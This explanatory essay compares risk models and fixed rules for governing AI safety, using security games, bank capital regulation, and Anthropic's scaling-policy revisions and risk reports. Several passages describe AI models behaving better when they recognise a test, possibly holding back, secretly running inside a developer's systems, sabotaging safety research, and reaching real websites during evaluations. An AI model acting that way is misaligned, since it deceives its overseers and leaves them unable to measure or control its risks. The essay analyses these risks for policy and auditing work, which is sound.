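Police and coastguards have used models that account for how attackers respond to security measures. In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to decide when to run checkpoints on the roads into the airport and where to send dog patrols. The program treats security as a game in which the police first commit to a random schedule, and attackers study it before choosing a target. It gives more valuable targets more protection, and the police can override the schedule.

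The US Coast Guard later used a similar program, PROTECT, for patrols in the port of Boston. Its designers didn't assume that attackers always find the best target. If $u_i$ is the value to the attacker of attacking target $i$, given the patrols, the probability of an attack there is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker chooses a target at random, and when $\lambda$ is very large, the attacker almost always chooses the best one. Values in between can represent an attacker who adapts but sometimes makes mistakes, though someone has to estimate $\lambda$.

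The evaluations were encouraging but indirect, because nobody can count the terrorist attacks that a patrol schedule prevented. In Boston, the designers compared PROTECT's schedules with those people had made, which followed a weekly pattern with many patrols on one day and few on another. A team of mock attackers also judged the port better protected after PROTECT was introduced. Tambe's group later ran a field experiment on Los Angeles trains, where fare dodging is common enough to count. Inspectors caught more fare dodgers with game-based schedules than with human-made ones.

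An AI developer could use the same idea to choose which sessions its staff review, so that attackers couldn't predict which ones would escape scrutiny. But these games usually give the attacker one attempt. If someone could attack the first site repeatedly without being caught, with a new draw for the guard each time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

$$1 - 0.625^5 \approx 90\%$$

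Randomising helps most when the attacker loses something by failing. A developer can close the account of anyone it catches, but this achieves little if a new account is free.

### Simple rules against opponents

Simple rules can work well against an opponent. In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds* (2020), Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig simulated many one-off games in which players were unsure of the payoffs, and compared simple rules with the more elaborate solutions of game theory. Players did well across a wide range of games by treating all of the opponent's options as equally likely and picking the action with the best average result. This rule ignores the opponent's interests, which can be an advantage when a player would probably misjudge them.

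In the two-site example, a government using this rule would compare an average loss of 30 with the guard at the first site and 50 with the guard at the second. It would choose the first site and lose 60 to an attacker who was watching. A more cautious rule, choosing the action with the least bad worst case, also puts the guard at the first site, but a government using it would expect to lose 60. Neither rule would have the government place the guard at random. A rule's success in one-off games against a mixture of opponents is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can study it first.

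### Estimates that age within months

With AI, estimates of what an attacker can do also go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute measures this with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. The first, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded six times, and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier one had failed to complete.

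That network was weakly defended, so the institute spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy. It has stronger security and no deliberate weak point. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
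|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The cost of a successful attack fell by 61% from the first model to the second. With $5,000, an attacker could afford about 12 successful attacks using GPT-6 Astra and about 30 using GPT-6.2 Astra.

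These figures don't show what it would cost to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute switched off the safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Comparing models on the same network is more informative than either cost alone.

Even the estimated rate of progress went out of date. The institute tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projection. A one-year forecast would show a 2.8-fold increase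 at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

The number of attacks can change just as abruptly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September 2026 that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks using AI since September. According to the Centre, AI had made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but they were still exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new abilities. In SaferAI's terms, the growth seems to have been in the number of attackers and attempts, which its experts found hardest to estimate.

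The Centre attributed the lower costs partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to other models, so anyone modelling the risk of one company's release has to consider what attackers could do without that release. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, models with downloadable weights were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking, and the gap has since narrowed. A developer that keeps a dangerous ability from the public may therefore delay attackers' access to it by months.

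Modellers can partly keep up by entering each new test score into an existing risk model, but this works only while the scores distinguish between AI models. Both versions of Astra solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, so that task can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

### Tests that a model recognises

Estimates based on tests also depend on a model behaving the same way in testing as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, did not behave the same way in both. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then, while on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI system can do something similar without being programmed to. Developers' system cards report that models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and that they may behave better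 when they think so.

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at a rate $p$ the rest of the time, testers will observe a rate of only

$$m = (1-r)p$$

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, its real rate of misbehaviour is ten times what testers measure. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 0.1%, but only the 300 tests the model didn't recognise would count, so the limit would be 1%. If the model recognised every test of some dangerous behaviour, a clean record would provide no evidence about how often that behaviour would occur in deployment.

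Testers don't know $r$. They can count how often a model mentions being tested, but that gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The count also becomes less useful as models gain more control over what they write in their reasoning, which Astra has done.

Whether a model recognises a test matters less when the test measures ability and the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy shows that it had the ability, even if it recognised the simulation. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or holding back. When a test measures behaviour, recognition can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, a model might attack a network more readily if it thinks the exercise is a game. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security tests.

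Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can similarly sample real sessions, where the model has no test to recognise, but they get this evidence only after release. Releasing a model in stages, as Utah is doing with its prescribing system, lets a developer collect some of this evidence while the model still has few users.

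## Which method is harder for a company to bend?

A company that releases a model in stages collects the evidence about its safety and usually decides what that evidence means. It also loses money if it decides against a wider release. A method that works when applied honestly may therefore fail in practice, because the company can skew an estimate or rewrite a rule. The best evidence on this comes from banking, where regulators have used both fixed ratios and the banks' own risk models, and loans default often enough for outsiders to check the results.

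### Banks that estimated their own risk

Under the second Basel agreement, a bank could get permission to use its own models to set its capital requirement. Its staff estimated each borrower's chance of default, and a formula converted the estimate into the capital the bank had to hold. A lower estimate reduced the requirement, so the bank could lend more with the same shareholders' money.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined individual loans in Germany, where banks switched to their own models at different times. This allowed the economists to compare loans under the models with loans still under the older approach. According to an earlier working paper with the same title, the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet the banks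 held less capital against them.

Two findings suggest that the banks' underestimates of risk were not all honest mistakes. Banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. They also charged higher interest on loans made under the models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than their official estimates implied. A bank can understate risk without lying outright, because it usually has several defensible models to choose from. If it always picks the one that requires the least capital, its estimates will be too low on average.

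Banks could gain from small errors in their risk estimates. For a standard corporate loan, the Basel formula required about €7.40 of capital per €100 lent if the chance of default was 1%, and about €9.20 if it was 2%. A bank that reported 1% when the true chance was 2% could therefore hold about 20% less capital against the loan.

In a brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would make banks safer. Their data are strong evidence that banks bent the models, but can't show how banks would have responded to a simpler rule.

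### How banks respond to a simple ratio

The leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, leaves a bank no default rates to estimate. But a bank can respond by changing what it owns. Suppose a bank with assets $A$ must hold capital of at least

$$K = \max(0.03A,\ 0.08wA)$$

where $w$ is the average risk weight of its assets, a number that is low for safe assets and high for risky ones. With €100 billion of assets and an average weight of 20%, the risk-based rule requires €1.6 billion and the leverage ratio €3 billion. The bank has to hold the larger amount. It can then replace safe bonds with riskier loans until the average weight reaches 37.5%, without needing any more capital.

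*The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2018) analyses this incentive. In its theoretical model, banks constrained by the leverage ratio take more risk, but the extra capital more than offsets the added risk. Its study of European banks supports this conclusion. In the example, the bank's capital nearly doubles, from €1.6 billion to €3 billion.

The risk-based rule stops the bank at 37.5%. With only a leverage ratio, the bank could keep buying riskier assets. The leverage ratio in turn limits what the bank can gain by understating its risks, since its capital can't fall below €3 billion however safe it claims its loans are.

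Supervisors can also detect evasion of a leverage ratio more easily than a biased risk estimate. A bank that responds to the ratio by taking more risk has to buy different assets, which show up in its accounts. Understating risk in an estimate changes only a number, and supervisors have to wait for defaults to discover it.

But banks had no power to change the 3%. AI developers write most of their own safety rules, so they can change them.

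### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels", which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

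The first version already had an escape clause, but it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The clause in the second version was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

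The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Williams and Freund's account show how the policy changed:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Capability levels, required safeguards and an implied pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broader escape clause, less frequent full assessments, new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
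| 2.2 | May 2025 | Theft by sophisticated insiders no longer covered by the current security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied pause; risk reports and a public list of safety goals added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for an oversight trust to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
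| 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated-research threshold revised again; fewer staff guaranteed an unredacted report |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and a company that is learning about a new danger should revise its rules. But the timing of others is uncomfortable. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to apply the standard to a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people jailbreaking the model, and that a few employees capable of stealing it would add little to that danger. This argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it earlier.

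The February rewrite also came when a threshold was close. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with version 3.0, includes an assessment that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the autonomy level requiring the next tier of safeguards, which the new version dropped. But the company was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and thought models would probably cross the threshold soon.

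In May, Anthropic changed CB-2, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts they would otherwise need. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company judged that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to say that the models fell short. Anthropic applied the new threshold when it released Fable 5.1.

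The automated-research threshold is even harder to pin down. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If models had been improving ninefold a year on some measure, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

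Version 3.4 also settles a case that Anthropic's staff had debated. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, and that AI restores it to normal. AI has doubled the speed of research, but the threshold isn't crossed because the overall trend hasn't accelerated. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, which a steady trend doesn't show. This is a reasonable definition, but the company that wrote it would also have to act on it.

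### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Holden Karnofsky made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, then joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. His main argument is that staff were under great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. Crossing the next thresholds would probably have obliged Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, and he saw no realistic way to do that in time without slowing or stopping development, perhaps for years. Karnofsky doesn't think the staff reached unreasonable conclusions, but he expected the pressure to grow.

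He also thinks ambitious targets help only if people can reach them. The old policy had worked well in making models harder to jailbreak for help with weapons. That work required departments with other priorities to cooperate, and having a public target helped. The later targets were so far out of reach that planning for them lost its urgency.

A pause by one company might not have persuaded anyone else, either. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping novices make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time unable to show either, and he thinks a company that paused because of such inconclusive evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

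The German loans support his point about incentives. Banks understated risk more when they gained more from doing so, and a long pause would cost an AI developer far more than some extra capital costs a bank. But the comparison also shows a drawback of his solution. If a bank's capital requirement didn't depend on its risk estimates, the bank would have no reason to understate them, but the estimates wouldn't protect anyone. Likewise, a developer can be franker about danger if admitting it has no consequences, but then the admission wouldn't protect anyone either.

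Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but later became more positive. In their view, Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

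They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would face public anger and perhaps regulators. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk while justifying deployment would provoke the same reaction. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's default has changed. Under the old policy, it planned strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did less. It now plans weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Its existing safeguards remain, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

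Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures that Anthropic can't match. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Broken promises

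Many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it, even though the policy had an escape clause. Critics of the change said some people had relied on the policy when making career decisions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), extends the complaint to the whole industry. He now expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find a way around it. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, "because that is what commitments are for". People rushing to release a product will always find reasons why their case shouldn't count. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but wants them to need much better evidence when a decision is pending,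 and to accept some real sacrifice.

However, he also expects the companies to take precautions when a model is obviously dangerous but falls below the written threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release.

Karnofsky could reply that a policy nobody can revise will keep its mistakes too. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the company should be able to revise the policy alone and at once. Anthropic currently only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If it had to wait six months between announcing a looser threshold and using it, it could still correct mistakes, but adjusting a threshold for a model awaiting release would be much harder.

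Even so, rewriting a rule is easier to detect than skewing an estimate. Anyone could compare versions 2.2 and 3.0 on the day Anthropic published the new one. Behn and his colleagues needed detailed loan records and years of default data to find what the German banks had done.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to make up for some of what the policy lost. The company must publish one every three to six months and explain whether the benefits justify the risk that remains after safeguards. In a trial report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the harm a model might cause through misalignment, which means acting against its developers' wishes. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

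The report of February 2026 covers four dangers and rates all of them in words:

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

In the section on sabotage, Anthropic considers eight ways a model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as doing deliberately poor safety research or hiding a weakness in code that future models could exploit. For each one, the company grades the reasons for reassurance as strong, moderate or weak. For a model that secretly keeps running inside Anthropic's systems, for example, it grades monitoring as weak and the model's apparent lack of motive as moderate, and it lists no other reason above weak. Anthropic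 gives no method for combining the grades, so readers can't check how they lead to "very low".

Describing risk in words also makes it hard to see how much the risk has changed. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. That wording would fit a 10% increase or a tenfold one.

The August report has a more formal structure. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: problems it already knows about, unknown problems that would appear in many situations, and unknown problems that would appear only in particular ones. The risk from the pathways it considers is then

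$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{3} P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ occurs, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic argues separately that its eight pathways cover the important dangers, and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic's argument is structured like a quantitative risk model but uses words instead of numbers. Anthropic considers unknown misalignment that appears in many situations "very unlikely" and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. One reader could take these to mean 1% and 60%, which leaves a 0.4% chance of an unprevented catastrophe. Another could take them to mean 0.1% and 80%, which leaves 0.02%. Both readings fit the words, but the first gives a risk 20 times as high.

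Although Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is true, calling it an accounting identity, he doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic would have to guess at precise figures, but it could publish ranges, as Righetti did for epidemics. Readers would then know whether "very low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million, and could hold the company to that range in its next report.

The terms also depend on a shared assumption, which is that models can't hide much from Anthropic's monitoring. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if the assumption is right and one in 100 if it is wrong, and that there is a 5% chance it is wrong. The total is

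$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006$$

and about 84% of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong. Improving the other estimates would barely change the answer.

One case gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Mowshowitz notes that during one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it searched its records after similar events at OpenAI.

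Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but wanted to allow for more uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report, with access to internal messages and code, and published the review. According to the review, senior staff had argued both for and against the change. If the rating could have gone either way, it depended partly on who won the argument, which is a weakness of verbal ratings, although Anthropic chose the less flattering rating in this case.

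METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the February report and found that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still have been correct, but readers had no good way to tell. The rating for automated research was the only one of the four that Anthropic gave without a qualification. The section is five pages long, compared with 45 pages on sabotage.

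### Eleven months without filters

The most serious disclosure in August, according to The Next Web, was that classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. Maintaining these classifiers is one of the few promises in version 3.0 that doesn't depend on competitors. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with checks too weak to stop even an amateur who wanted a weapon.

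A setting intended for internal use caused this by turning off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers of suspicious traffic would not have seen these conversations. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the messages people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the safety tests. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

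Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, but that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely. It also raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not considered these platforms.

In this case, Anthropic had a clear rule and a risk assessment, and both failed because its staff were wrong about a fact. Nobody seems to have bent either one. A numerical model would have failed in the same way if the modeller had entered the classifiers' success rate in tests and assumed the classifiers were running everywhere.

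The disclosure is good evidence for risk reports. Outsiders would probably never have found the gap, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping quiet about it. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports and changed his mind because of how much the company revealed. But readers can't know whether it left out other findings. The review by Mythos 5 called one incident among the most informative about the models' behaviour, criticised Anthropic for completely redacting it, and suggested that the company could have published a less detailed account.

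### What outside checking adds

An auditor could have found the missing classifiers simply by sending a planted request from a contractor's account and checking whether anything blocked it. Checking a rule like this takes access but not much judgement. Auditing an estimate is harder, and the German study could do it only because loans default often. If a bank predicts a 1% default rate, an auditor looking at 1,000 independent loans should expect about ten defaults. If the prediction were right, twenty or more would occur only about once in 300 such samples. No auditor can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. AI auditors would have to check the parts of the estimate they can count, such as the share of traffic that classifiers cover, or how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour.

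They could also question how a company uses marginal risk, the danger that its own models add when others already exist. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models and criminals can easily switch between them. Withdrawing any one model would prevent almost no harm, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, however high the total risk is. Anthropic's policy requires the company to discuss total risk as well, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any report in which marginal risk plays a major role.

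Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the missing information is important enough to require a review. Since April the trust has been able to demand a review of any report, but it had not done so for the August one.

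When a full review happens, the terms are fairly strong. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see everything except what the law requires the company to withhold, and they may publish criticism of the report as long as they don't reveal confidential information. A separate yearly review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Its reviewers could confirm that a report came out on time without checking whether "very low" was right.

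Who pays the auditor also matters. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

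The American plan for AI looks more like the old system in Gujarat. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord signed in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts before then may have little to check a company against except the company's own policy.
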